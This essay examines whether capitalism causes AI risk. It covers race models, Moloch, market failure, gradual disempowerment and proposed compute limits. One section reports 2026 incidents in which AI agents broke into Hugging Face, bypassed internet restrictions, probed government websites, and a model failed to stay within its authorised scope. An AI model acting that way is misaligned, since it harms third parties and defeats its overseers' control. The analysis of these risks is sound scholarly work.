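Suppose two developers are competing to build the first superintelligent machine, and the winner gets a prize worth 100 (the numbers here are invented for illustration). Each developer can be careful or fast. A careful developer's machine is safe, while a fast developer's machine causes a disaster one time in ten. D is the loss that a developer itself bears in a disaster, which may be a tiny part of the total harm.

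If both are careful, each wins half the time and there is no disaster. If only one is fast, it wins 90 per cent of the time, so the risk of disaster is a tenth of 90 per cent, or 9 per cent. If both are fast, each again wins half the time, but the winning machine is always a hurried one and the risk is 10 per cent. A developer's expected payoff is 100 times its chance of winning, minus D times the chance of a disaster:

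| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 50 | 10 − 0.09D |
| Developer is fast | 90 − 0.09D | 50 − 0.10D |

Against a careful rival, a developer does better by being fast if 90 − 0.09D is greater than 50, which means D is below about 444. Against a fast rival, it does better by being fast if 50 − 0.10D is greater than 10 − 0.09D, which means D is below 4,000. So if D is below 444, a developer does best to be fast whatever its rival does. If D is 200, both are fast and get 30 each, although they would have got 50 each by being careful. A developer that was careful alone would get −8.

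When D is between 444 and 4,000, there are two stable outcomes, one where both developers are careful and one where both are fast. If D is 1,000, two careful developers get 50 each, and neither wants to speed up alone because its payoff would drop to 0. Two fast developers get minus 50 each, but one that slowed down alone would get minus 80, because it would give up most of its chance of winning and reduce the risk only from 10 per cent to 9. Developers in this range would be careful if they could trust each other. When D is above 4,000, being careful is better even against a fast rival.

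If one owner had both developers, that owner would get the 100 whichever won. Speed would only add risk, so care would be better at any D above zero. In this sense competition causes the danger, since the same people with the same technology would be careful if they had no rival.

That result depends on the assumption that having the machine sooner is worth nothing. If early arrival added 20 to the prize, a single owner would hurry whenever D was below 200. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, told Lovely that some technologists would risk everybody's lives for a chance to live forever. To such people, a few years' delay would be a great loss. Lovely can therefore blame both rivalry and concentrated power without contradicting himself, though reducing one may make the other worse.

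### What a developer stands to lose

A company cannot lose more than it owns, so its D may be small, but the people who run it have a very large D if they expect to die in the disaster. An executive who values her own life at 100 times the prize has a D of 10,000, and on the numbers above she should be careful whatever her rival does. She would race against a careful rival only if she believed that a hurried machine had less than about a 0.44 per cent chance of causing a disaster, instead of 10 per cent. If her rival was already racing, she would race too if she thought the chance was below 4 per cent.

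Pressure from investors is therefore only a partial explanation. Some executives who race presumably think the risk is tiny or nonexistent. Yann LeCun, then in charge of AI at Meta, said in a debate about extinction, "If it's dangerous, we won't build it." In January 2023, Altman described his worst case as "lights out for all of us", but that November he said he didn't think we would all go extinct. Lovely points out that OpenAI had meanwhile come closer to making a profit. Commercial success may have made Altman more optimistic, in which case the market contributes to the danger by changing what people believe, or it may only have changed what he was willing to say.

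Other people think the danger is high and carry on working, as Hubinger does at Anthropic, perhaps because they expect someone else to do worse. Suppose the executive believes that her rival's machine, if hurried, would cause a disaster 20 per cent of the time, and that her own, if hurried, would do so 10 per cent of the time. If she is careful while the rival races, the rival wins nine times in ten and the risk is 18 per cent. If she races too, each wins half the time and the risk is 15 per cent. In this case, the more she fears disaster, the stronger her reason to race, even if she cares nothing for the prize. Several companies can each believe that their rivals would do worse, but they cannot all be right.

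A few people do not consider human extinction much of a loss. Larry Page, a cofounder of Google, has reportedly called efforts to prevent it "speciesist", and the AI researcher Richard Sutton told Lovely that biological extinction was "not the point". Their D could be close to zero even if they expected to die. Lovely also suspects that founders are unusual. Many people have come to believe that AI could wipe out humanity, he observes, but only the most ambitious and risk-tolerant of them started companies. Markets make this selection easier because anyone who can persuade investors can start a company, whatever more cautious people think.

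### Racing to the Precipice

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a more general model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams differ in ability, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, giving up safety to gain speed. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its machine causes no disaster. A disaster leaves every team with nothing.

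No team in this model can shift the loss from a disaster onto other people, yet teams may still cut corners on safety. Their motive is enmity, the paper's term for how much a team minds if another team wins. Every team takes full precautions when there is no enmity. At full enmity, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster, so a team about to lose has no reason to avoid taking risks.

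When the teams know one another's abilities, the leader's level of safety is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 1, safety is 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70 per cent. Halving the enmity raises safety to 0.6 and cuts the risk to 40 per cent. If enmity is 0.3 or lower, the leader can take every precaution without giving the team behind it a reason to take more risk.

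The paper finds that extra teams can increase the danger, which fits Lovely's argument. More surprisingly, it finds that information about the teams' abilities also increases the danger. A team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how little safety it must give up to get ahead. This counts against the hope that openness between competitors will make a race safer.

Both this model and the two-developer illustration assume that coming first matters enormously. Carmakers can do well in second place, and if AI companies could too, they would have much less reason to cut corners. Lovely expects AI to be a winner-takes-all business, like much of the software industry.

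### When the rivals are states

The table of payoffs does not change if the two developers are the United States and China instead of two companies. Each government still does best by being fast when its D is below 444, and a single authority over both would still prefer care. So a dangerous race does not require a market economy.

States may have stronger reasons to hurry than companies do, because a government may fear that the winner will dominate it, while a company that comes second loses sales. If the payoff for losing is −100 instead of zero, the two thresholds double, to about 889 and 8,000. But a government that cared about its citizens would include their deaths in its D, which a company need not do.

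Lovely recognises this by giving geopolitics a layer of its own, although he thinks people often invoke foreign adversaries cynically. Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that one peril of slowing down was that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". That June, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner and two political scientists reported that Chinese researchers thought their language models were at least two to three years behind American ones. They argued that an American slowdown would probably slow Chinese developers too, because those developers relied heavily on reproducing foreign research. If they were right, the table is misleading, because it treats each side's speed as a separate choice, when a leader can slow the whole race by itself if its follower copies it. The estimate of the gap is old, but the argument about copying does not depend on the gap's exact size.

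A race can also continue after the rival has dropped out. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was not close to building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left when he learned this, but hardly anyone else did. The project was a government monopoly with no customers, and it continued because of the war with Japan, suspicion of the Soviet Union, and perhaps curiosity about whether the bomb would work.

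### Moloch

When someone blames capitalism, rationalists usually reply that the trouble comes from competition in general. They often call it "Moloch", after Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Alexander uses the name for situations in which everyone sacrifices something they value to keep up, and nobody ends up ahead. He took it from a poem by Allen Ginsberg. In the Bible, Moloch is a god associated with child sacrifice.

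One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste reduces every farm's earnings by $1, so together they wipe out all the profit. If they all install filters, at $300 a month each, each earns $700. But a farmer who switches off his filter earns $999, while everyone else gets $699. Others copy him until the lake is polluted again and nobody makes any money.

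Competition can also lead people to take dangerous shortcuts in planned economies. In October 1960 a Soviet missile exploded on its launch pad in Kazakhstan and killed dozens of people. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who was in charge, was eager to launch before the anniversary of the revolution in November, and he had allowed repairs on the fuelled rocket instead of draining it and starting again. The Soviet Union was competing with the United States, and the design bureau that built the missile was competing with another Soviet bureau.

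China's Great Leap Forward is harder for those who blame markets to explain than the Soviet Union, which they can say was reacting to a capitalist rival. In 1958 local Chinese officials competed to report record harvests, many of which they made up. The state then took grain based on these figures, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. Mao hoped to overtake Britain in industry, but the officials who invented the harvests were trying to outdo neighbouring counties and please their superiors.

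These cases show that markets are not the only cause of such races, but a market may still be causing the present one. The rationalists' reply is therefore stronger as a warning about remedies than as a denial that the market is the cause. Abolishing private AI companies would remove one source of competition but leave others, such as governments, armies and ambitious officials.

Markets have also made this race unusually fast. Companies invested more than $600 billion in AI between 2020 and 2022, Lovely reports, while only about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety research, according to a September 2022 estimate. The Soviet Union, by contrast, decided in the late 1960s to copy IBM's computers instead of relying on its own designs. Without private investment, dangerous AI might have arrived decades later, leaving more time to research how to control it. But Lovely's essay ends by describing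 the conflict as "capitalism versus humanity", which is too simple because governments could run the same race without capitalism.

### An ordinary market failure

Lovely's book has admirers outside the left. His post *Obsolete is a Financial Times Best Economics Book of 2026!* lists praise from the business press and the populist right as well as from Jacobin. In *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, the economist James Miller reaches much the same conclusion as Lovely from the theory he teaches undergraduates.

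Miller begins with Smith's observation that people care more about a small injury to themselves than about the deaths of many distant strangers. Markets work well despite this, because a baker who wants money has to make bread that customers like. They work badly when some of the harm falls on people outside the bargain. If a bakery is merely noisy, it can pay the neighbours or give them free bread. If it pollutes a whole city, there are too many victims to bargain with, but the city can regulate it. Pollution that spreads around the world requires agreement between governments. When the benefits come now and the harm comes much later, politicians have little reason to act.

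AI risk combines the hardest features of these cases, and experts also disagree about whether the harm is real. Bostrom made part of this argument in 2002 by treating protection from extinction as a public good. Miller explains why people who believe in the danger may keep contributing to it. A researcher who resigns slows the work only by the difference between her ability and her replacement's. This reasoning is less convincing for a chief executive, who can move a company's money from one kind of research to another.

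Ronald Coase showed that the victims of an externality can sometimes solve the problem by paying the person responsible to stop. For AI, the victims would include billions of people, many not yet born, and they would first have to agree on which systems were dangerous. Such bargains also need secure property and working courts, which a machine that seized control might destroy.

If Miller is right, the danger can be predicted from liberal economics, as an extreme case of the market failures that liberal economists expect the state to correct. Critics who say that liberal assumptions keep people from seeing the role of markets therefore have to explain how a free-market economist saw it so easily.

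Miller and Lovely disagree mainly about whether such failures are exceptional. Miller sees AI as a technology that happens to exploit the weaknesses of a generally successful system, as if a demon inspired by Karl Marx had designed it. He suggests letting AI companies collude so that they behave more like the single owner in the illustration. Lovely regards monopolies, pyramid-style sales schemes and poisoned rivers as normal results of seeking profit, and compares them to the unwanted behaviour that an AI's goal can produce.

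### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a new policy that dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This policy change is the most direct evidence for the market-cause claim, because Anthropic made its own rule for stopping depend on competition. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader's caution also depends on the size of its lead. Toner had earlier praised Anthropic for avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that followed ChatGPT, so the change came at a company with a reputation for restraint. But the change does not prove that Anthropic released anything unsafe. Someone who sincerely believed that less careful rivals would otherwise win could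 have written the same rule.

That summer both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their work. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

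OpenAI paused again in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* traces the decision to an agent that bypassed its internet restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the pause to earlier incidents involving American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and it did not make resuming depend on what its rivals did.

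Competition evidently leaves companies some freedom, because these pauses should not have happened if being fast were always the best choice, as it is in the illustration when D is low. But the summer pauses lasted only weeks, and they followed incidents that had already caused damage or alarm. A company whose agents have broken into somebody else's computers has to worry about lawsuits, investigators and nervous customers, so more of the harm falls on the company itself. It has much less reason to stop for a danger that has no visible warning signs yet.

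OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Cancelling a major release is expensive, so this counts against the idea that companies will launch anything to stay ahead. The decision doesn't clearly show that OpenAI put safety before profit, because businesses do not want to buy an agent that exceeds its authority.

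Lovely can say that OpenAI did the amount of alignment work that helped it compete. But he could say this about nearly any precaution, since a reputation for safety is usually good for business. Better evidence against him would be a company that gave up a product its customers were fully satisfied with, solely because of a risk to other people.

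## Whether markets would leave people in control once AI does most work

A product can satisfy everyone who buys it and still harm other people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future even if developers solved misalignment completely and every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted, because owners would go on replacing workers, managers and officials with cheaper and better AI.

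Companies, governments and even cultures need people to keep them running, which gives people influence over them. *Position*, the version of the argument presented at a machine-learning conference, calls this an implicit alignment with human preferences. The paper argues that AI could weaken both this alignment and the explicit controls that work alongside it, such as voting and consumer choice.

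### How people could lose control without a takeover

The process would begin with wages. Employers pay people because they need their work, so if AI does most jobs for less, a smaller share of income goes to workers. Total wages could still rise if the economy grew enough. Suppose wages fall from 60 per cent of an economy's income to 10 per cent. If the economy has tripled, total wages are half what they were, but if it has grown tenfold, they are two-thirds higher. People might therefore feel prosperous for years while the economy depended less and less on their work.

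Governments would then depend less on ordinary citizens. Butterick points out that in 2023 the United States government got 48 per cent of its revenue from income taxes and 36 per cent from payroll taxes. These figures somewhat overstate its dependence on workers, because income tax also falls on dividends and capital gains. A government funded by taxes on AI companies and defended by autonomous weapons would lose little if citizens stopped working or refused to fight. Kulveit and colleagues think such a government would have "little incentive to ensure citizens' representation".

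Companies make what people with money will buy. As the owners of AI accounted for more of the spending, more land and electricity would go to data centres, for example, and less to housing. People would also lose their usual ways of objecting. Strikes work because they stop production, and revolutions have often succeeded because soldiers refused to shoot. Machines that did what their owners wanted would keep production going during a strike and would shoot when ordered to.

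David Krueger, who co-wrote the paper, raised part of this worry in 2020 with Andrew Critch, another AI researcher. Their *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* lists the economic displacement of humans among the social conditions that could make a catastrophe more likely. In a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Critch imagined companies automating their management one after another because those that did outcompeted the rest. In his scenario, the automated companies sell metal, machines and services to one another, too fast for anyone to follow. Eventually they use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

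Trade between machines could produce this ending only if governments let companies destroy the atmosphere, so the important step in Critch's story is the loss of political control. The main dispute is whether people would keep that control once they were no longer needed for work.

### Whether AI would make democracies resemble oil states

Butterick, a lawyer for plaintiffs suing AI companies, thinks markets would not leave people in control once AI does most work. He begins with a tomato harvester that the University of California developed in the 1950s. Only large growers could afford it. The machine worked as intended, but the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and some 32,000 jobs disappeared.

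He grants the AI companies their most attractive promise, that nearly everyone will have more and better goods. But he expects the companies to hand out those goods themselves, as employers did in nineteenth-century company towns, because they would rather give things away than pay high taxes. The First Amendment stops the government from denying unemployment benefits to an American who insults it, but a company could cut off a critic. People who relied on AI companies for food and medicine would also tend to take the companies' side against the government.

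This prediction is the weakest part of his argument. A company that no longer needed people as workers or customers would have no obvious reason to feed them unless it feared what they might do otherwise, in which case they would still have some power.

His comparison with oil is stronger. A government that lives on oil revenue needs little tax from its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them. The Gulf monarchies give their citizens housing, healthcare and public jobs, but no say in who rules. Venezuela shows that this can also happen in a democracy. It was stable and democratic from 1958 until the 1990s. Hugo Chávez then won an election, spent oil money on popular social programmes, and used his popularity to take control of the courts and end term limits. Norway also found oil, and remained a democracy. Butterick mentions its high dropout rates and undisciplined public finances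 as signs that oil has done it some harm, but these problems are minor compared with dictatorship.

Goldstein and Salib deny that the comparison with "rentier states" fits AI. Kulveit and colleagues rely on a theory from the economist Hazem Beblawi, who was describing countries that receive money from abroad for something only a few citizens help to produce. He said that even a large domestic source of such income was not enough to make a country a rentier state. In these countries, the state usually owns the oil. Goldstein and Salib expect citizens to own AI and pay tax on what it earns, so citizens could threaten to withhold the tax or shut down production, much as workers can strike today.

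But only the owners of AI could do this, and they may be a small group. Goldstein and Salib reply that a small group would be easy to outvote. A dictator can stay in power by bribing a few generals, but a democratic leader needs the support of about half the voters. That is far too many to bribe one by one, so the cheapest way to win is to provide things that everyone can use. If one company owned all the AI, a politician could win by promising to tax or seize it.

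The treatment of pensioners is some evidence that votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. Pensioners can't strike, yet few politicians in rich democracies dare to cut their pensions. But workers have a reason to support pensions, since they expect to grow old themselves, and pensioners don't face a rival that controls the police, the banks and the power grid. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, thinks a dominant AI sector could carry out the equivalent of a national strike by denying a country access to essential software. If so, the power to stop production would pass from workers to the companies that replaced them, and voters might find it much harder to seize such a company than Goldstein and Salib suppose.

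### A superintelligence that serves markets

Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, argues that even the rich would eventually lose, whereas Butterick assumes that somebody will profit. Pueyo is an ecologist who supports degrowth, the movement to deliberately shrink the material side of rich economies. In his thought experiment, engineers have worked out how to give AI the goals they want, and superintelligence arrives in a strictly neoliberal world where governments mainly serve markets.

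The firms in this world undergo something like natural selection. Those that keep the most money for reinvestment grow fastest and crowd out the others. Pueyo writes the amount that all firms together keep, their retained earnings, as an equation, which in simplified form is:

$$RE = F - wL - (i + \delta)K - g$$

F is the value of what the firms produce, w is the wage, L is the amount of labour, K is capital, δ is the rate at which capital wears out, g is net tax, and i is the rate at which firms pay dividends and interest to households. Wages and payments to owners both reduce retained earnings, so selection favours firms that pay as little as possible.

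The effect can be large. In a hypothetical example, two firms start with equal capital and each earn 10 per cent a year on it. One pays half of its earnings to its owners, while the other reinvests everything. After fifty years, the first has grown about elevenfold and the second about 117-fold, so the second has 91 per cent of the two firms' combined capital. In the extreme case, Pueyo writes, firms would produce only for one another, and this "would serve no purpose". He compares people who still received profits to parasites on an organism more intelligent than they are.

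He also disputes Bostrom's view that even a tiny share of an astronomically large economy would make people rich. He argues that if most of the growth is in online services while food remains scarce, firms will bid up the price of land and energy, and people with a tiny share may not be able to afford food.

Pueyo argues carefully for what selection would do, but he assumes that nobody interferes with it. He spends only a few paragraphs on why governments would find it hard to regain control, chiefly citing global competition and dependence on computers. His claim that owners would lose out is also incomplete. Amazon paid no dividend in its first quarter-century on the stock market, yet its shareholders grew rich because they could sell their shares as the price rose. Owners lose only if they can no longer sell their shares or replace the directors. Pueyo suggests that firms without effective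 owners would outcompete the rest, but somebody would first have to give such firms a great deal of capital and then give up control of it.

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) extend the case to today's technology, arguing that an economy devoted to endless growth can hardly produce AI that serves human wellbeing, because it would train AI to pursue growth too. A superintelligent system might then treat people as one more resource.

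They assume this connection between the economy's goal and the machine's goal. But a company that wants to grow can sell products that have no such goal, such as bicycles and hearing aids. Developers likewise train language models to answer questions and finish tasks, and don't have to train them to raise GDP. Their claim that competition and the pursuit of speed work against safety is stronger, but it is the familiar argument about developers racing each other.

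O'Neill and colleagues compared 417 occupations and found that, on estimates from 2013, the jobs easiest to automate tended to be the least satisfying. On estimates from 2023, which take account of language models, the relationship weakens or even reverses, and teachers and therapists are now among those exposed. The estimates measure which tasks AI could take over, not whether employers will replace anyone. But if O'Neill and colleagues are right, people could lose work they value even if the government replaced all their wages. For this reason, the researchers would prefer a guaranteed job to a basic income.

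### Morozov and the habit of relying on private technology

In *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 essay for the New York Times, the writer Evgeny Morozov argued that the promise of AGI strengthens neoliberalism by encouraging three of its beliefs: that private companies do things better than public bodies, that adapting to bad conditions is wiser than changing them, and that efficiency matters more than other social aims. A city that expects brilliant AI tutors, for example, may see less reason to repair its schools. Morozov compared AI companies to Uber, whose investors paid for cheap rides until the company had to make money and raised prices.

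Econlib, which replied to Morozov, is a free-market economics website. Defenders of markets have a fairly good answer to the Uber example, since many cities had limited the number of taxis for decades and passengers had paid for the shortage. A school system could also buy AI tutors and remain public. Morozov identifies a real temptation for officials who are short of money, but his argument is about what people believe about AGI and would apply even if nobody ever built it. It is not a reason to think that AGI itself would make public services impossible.

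### The case for markets

Goldstein and Salib defend markets with three standard arguments and ask whether each would survive advanced AI.

O'Neill and colleagues suggest that AGI might remove an old objection to central planning, that nobody could do the necessary calculations. Goldstein and Salib first reply that Hayek's problem of scattered knowledge would remain, because people often don't know what they want until they face a price. A passenger may not know how much she values a window seat until an airline asks for $15. A powerful computer can add up such choices, but somebody still has to make them. This is a good argument against planning, though it helps only those who have money, because someone with nothing to spend has no effect on prices, however badly she wants the seat.

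Goldstein and Salib also argue that markets allocate goods well. Under ideal conditions, competitive markets reach what economists call a Pareto efficient result, in which nobody can gain unless someone else loses. But an economy in which one family owns every machine and everyone else starves can also be Pareto efficient, because feeding the others would leave the family with less. They know this, and they expect governments to tax and redistribute. So their argument for leaving production to markets depends on the claim that democracies will keep redistributing once AI does most of the work.

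Markets reward innovation, because firms that invent something useful take business from firms that don't. This could remain true even if no people worked at these firms, so it is weak evidence about who would benefit.

Goldstein and Salib think that most known market failures would become less serious. On concentration, they note that Rockefeller and Carnegie once dominated oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates today. An owner who hoards a resource encourages others to invent a substitute, and a government can break up a company that grows too powerful. Carvalho expects AI companies to be harder to break up, because AI would be an input to almost all mental work, companies could sell it everywhere at once, and governments might protect its makers for national security. He admits that much depends on how easily rivals can catch up with the leading models. Like Goldstein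 and Salib, he supports competition policy, which he regards as a critical tool.

Goldstein and Salib are also optimistic about externalities. They say most are local and that AI should make it easier to measure a harm and bargain over it. But gradual disempowerment is an externality that isn't local. An employer who replaces a clerk with software keeps the whole saving, while the slight loss of bargaining power falls on everyone who works for a living. Many such replacements could together change who governs, even though each one matters too little for anyone to bargain over it.

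### What Marx got wrong

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib argue that people who predict gradual disempowerment are repeating Marx's mistake. Marx saw real dangers in early industrial capitalism, including low wages and the accumulation of capital in a few hands, and predicted that they would lead to a crisis. But wages rose, and democracies built welfare states. Goldstein and Salib say that Marx failed to foresee how liberal societies would respond, just as nobody in the nineteenth century could have told a coal miner that his descendants might be ultrasound technicians.

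How reassuring this is depends on why societies responded. Goldstein and Salib themselves use a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which the rich give the poor the vote because the poor might otherwise revolt. Promising higher benefits would not be enough, because the rich could break the promise once the danger had passed, but the vote is hard to take back. Carvalho similarly says that advanced economies built welfare states to prevent socialist revolution. If they are right, Marx's forecast failed partly because workers could revolt and employers needed them, and AI might remove both conditions.

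Goldstein and Salib offer two answers to this possibility. The first is that new technology may put powerful weapons within reach of ordinary people, so governments might have more to fear from citizens than they do now. That could well be true, but a world in which anyone can threaten mass destruction would be dangerous in other ways. They also suggest that AI agents with their own goals might demand redistribution, but this answer fails if every AI pursues only its owner's goals.

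Goldstein and Salib acknowledge some of the conditions their argument needs. They defend democracies in which AI is privately owned, and they say things might be very different if a government owned a single dominant AI. Votes also have to remain scarce. If AI systems could vote, whoever bought the most computing power could create the most voters and buy elections, and they think constitutions would have to prevent this. Their account also offers little reassurance to people living under dictatorships when AI arrives.

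### What a person's work would be worth

All of this is less urgent if people keep earning good wages, and Goldstein and Salib think critics are too quick to assume they won't. Even if AI is better at every task, it may be profitable to leave some tasks to people. Suppose a computer can earn $500 an hour designing drugs, and can do in six minutes the bookkeeping that takes a person an hour. Using it for that bookkeeping costs $50 in lost drug design, so a firm would pay a person up to $50 an hour instead. If better AI makes an hour of drug design ten times as valuable, the firm would pay up to $500 for the same hour of bookkeeping, so wages rise in this case.

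The same example shows how wages could collapse. If computers become so plentiful that an extra hour on one earns only $1, the bookkeeper's hour is worth 10 cents. Even a high wage could be too low to live on. At $50 an hour, the bookkeeper earns $400 in an eight-hour day, which is not enough if data centres bid up the price of land and power until a day's food and shelter cost $500. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge this exception, which is essentially the danger Pueyo described. They add that explaining a task to a person might one day be more work for a machine than doing it.

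Carvalho questions the assumption that people will stay as capable as they are now. Students who expect AI to outperform them have less reason to spend years learning a skill, so later students will have fewer skilled people to learn from. In the extreme case he describes, human productivity collapses and total output may shrink. He calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but terrible outcome, and compares it to the devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism. The comparison is a warning that a whole society can lose its skills and institutions, though colonised peoples also suffered conquest, disease and the theft of their land.

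### Whether people would let it happen

Gradual scenarios can make people seem passive. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that they include many processes that make things worse and almost none that would slow them down. People organise against technologies, often well before those technologies reach their full effect. The Luddites broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over the use of AI. Many of the workers under threat today are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. Jedlička thinks the expectation of superhuman AI could cause a sudden social upheaval, or "social singularity", before the technology itself arrives.

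He also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's ruling party can slow or redirect AI for its own reasons. A loss of control in one country might serve as a warning to others.

Jedlička shows that a smooth decline is unlikely, but not that resistance would succeed. The British government sent soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines stayed in use. He accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades, and that people whose livelihoods depend on AI companies might form a powerful bloc to defend those companies, much as Butterick predicts. His examples also come from times when employers still needed most workers, so they are better evidence about the next few years, while that is still true, than about a fully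 automated economy.

### The quantities in dispute

Whether people stay in control depends most on how replaceable their labour turns out to be, and the last few tasks left to them matter more than their number suggests. If AI did 95 per cent of the work in a hospital but patients insisted on human nurses, the nurses could become very well paid as everything else became cheap. They would lose this advantage if patients stopped minding whether their nurses were human. Butterick reports that American productivity rose by 74.4 per cent in the decades after 1973 while wages rose by 9.2 per cent, which suggests that workers can fall behind long before anything replaces them. Economists dispute the size of this gap, because it depends on how they adjust for prices and whether they count benefits such as health insurance.

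Who owns the machines also matters. According to Federal Reserve figures for the mid-2020s, the poorer half of American households held about 2.5 per cent of all household wealth. If they received a quarter of all wages and 2.5 per cent of the income from capital, they would get 16 per cent of national income when wages made up 60 per cent of it. If wages fell to 10 per cent, they would get less than 5 per cent, and the economy would have to grow to about 3.4 times its size to keep their income the same. If they owned half the capital, the same fall in wages would leave them far better off than before, even without growth.

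A tax could have much the same effect. On these numbers, taxing income from capital at about 26 per cent and sharing the revenue equally among everyone would give the poorer half as much as they had at first, again without any growth. Many countries already tax profits at similar rates, so a tax of this size is not impossible. But O'Neill and colleagues object that redistributing income does not redistribute wealth or the power that comes with it. A yearly payment lasts only as long as somebody can make the owners pay it, while people who own shares can vote them and sell them. Timing also matters, because a country could spread ownership far more easily while employers still need its people to work.

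## Whether the remedies proposed are liberal ones

Most liberals would recognise a tax on capital that pays everyone an equal share as a liberal remedy. The best-known remedies for the risk of extinction are much harsher. In a 2023 article for TIME, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky asked governments to shut down every large computer cluster that trains AI, track all sales of the specialised chips, and cap the computing power that anyone, including armies, may use for training. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, he wanted the others to be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

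MIRI, where he works, has since turned this into a draft agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and restrict dangerous AI research, while letting people keep the AI they already use. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest making it illegal to keep more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

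Liberals usually defend private property, free trade and freedom of research, but the people who hold the doctrine most firmly want to restrict all three. This is a puzzle for critics who say that the doctrine takes market society for granted.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the most general argument for such measures. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

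Nuclear weapons were a grey ball because they require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had discovered that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery were enough to make a nuclear bomb. Governments could close physics departments and confiscate glass, but the secret would get out, and in a large enough population somebody would use it.

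The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

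- Limited capacity for preventive policing: states cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from breaking the law, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act.
- Limited capacity for global governance: the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when vital national security interests are at stake.
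- Diverse motivations: many people and states act largely from self-interest, such as a desire for money, power or comfort, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom considers changing people's motives, but thinks it would do little against a weapon that anyone can make. Suppose 100,000 people would use such a weapon, and the number of users needed to devastate civilisation is equally likely to be between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, and so on up to 100,000. Devastation would then be certain. Persuading half of them not to use it would lower the chance only to about 94 per cent.

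The state would therefore have to catch almost everyone who tried. Bostrom describes a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone would wear around the neck. Software would analyse the recordings and alert an officer, who could send the police. He calculates that the system would cost $140 a person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

He does not recommend building it. He regards the hypothesis as an open question and says it gives some reason to favour stronger surveillance and global governance, which other considerations might outweigh. Readers often miss this, which is easy to do because the paper's summary of policy implications states with little qualification that a general defence against such weapons would need real-time worldwide surveillance.

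The freedom tag also addresses a different problem from the one AI now poses. Bostrom mentions the race to build superintelligence only in a note, as a case where a few powerful actors have strong incentives to take risks with everybody's lives. Dealing with such cases requires an authority over states. He warns that better domestic surveillance might make them worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on states that could tax and conscript their people effectively. Training a leading AI model takes an enormous data centre, which inspectors can find without making anyone wear a camera.

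A halt to large AI training runs would probably interfere more with ordinary freedoms the longer it lasted. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given system to a third every year, a system that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 410 in five years and two in ten. The authority enforcing the halt would have to keep lowering its ceiling on computing power, as Yudkowsky proposed, and would eventually have to inspect people's homes. It could avoid this by stopping the research that improves the algorithms, but then it would be policing what scientists may study.

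### The singleton

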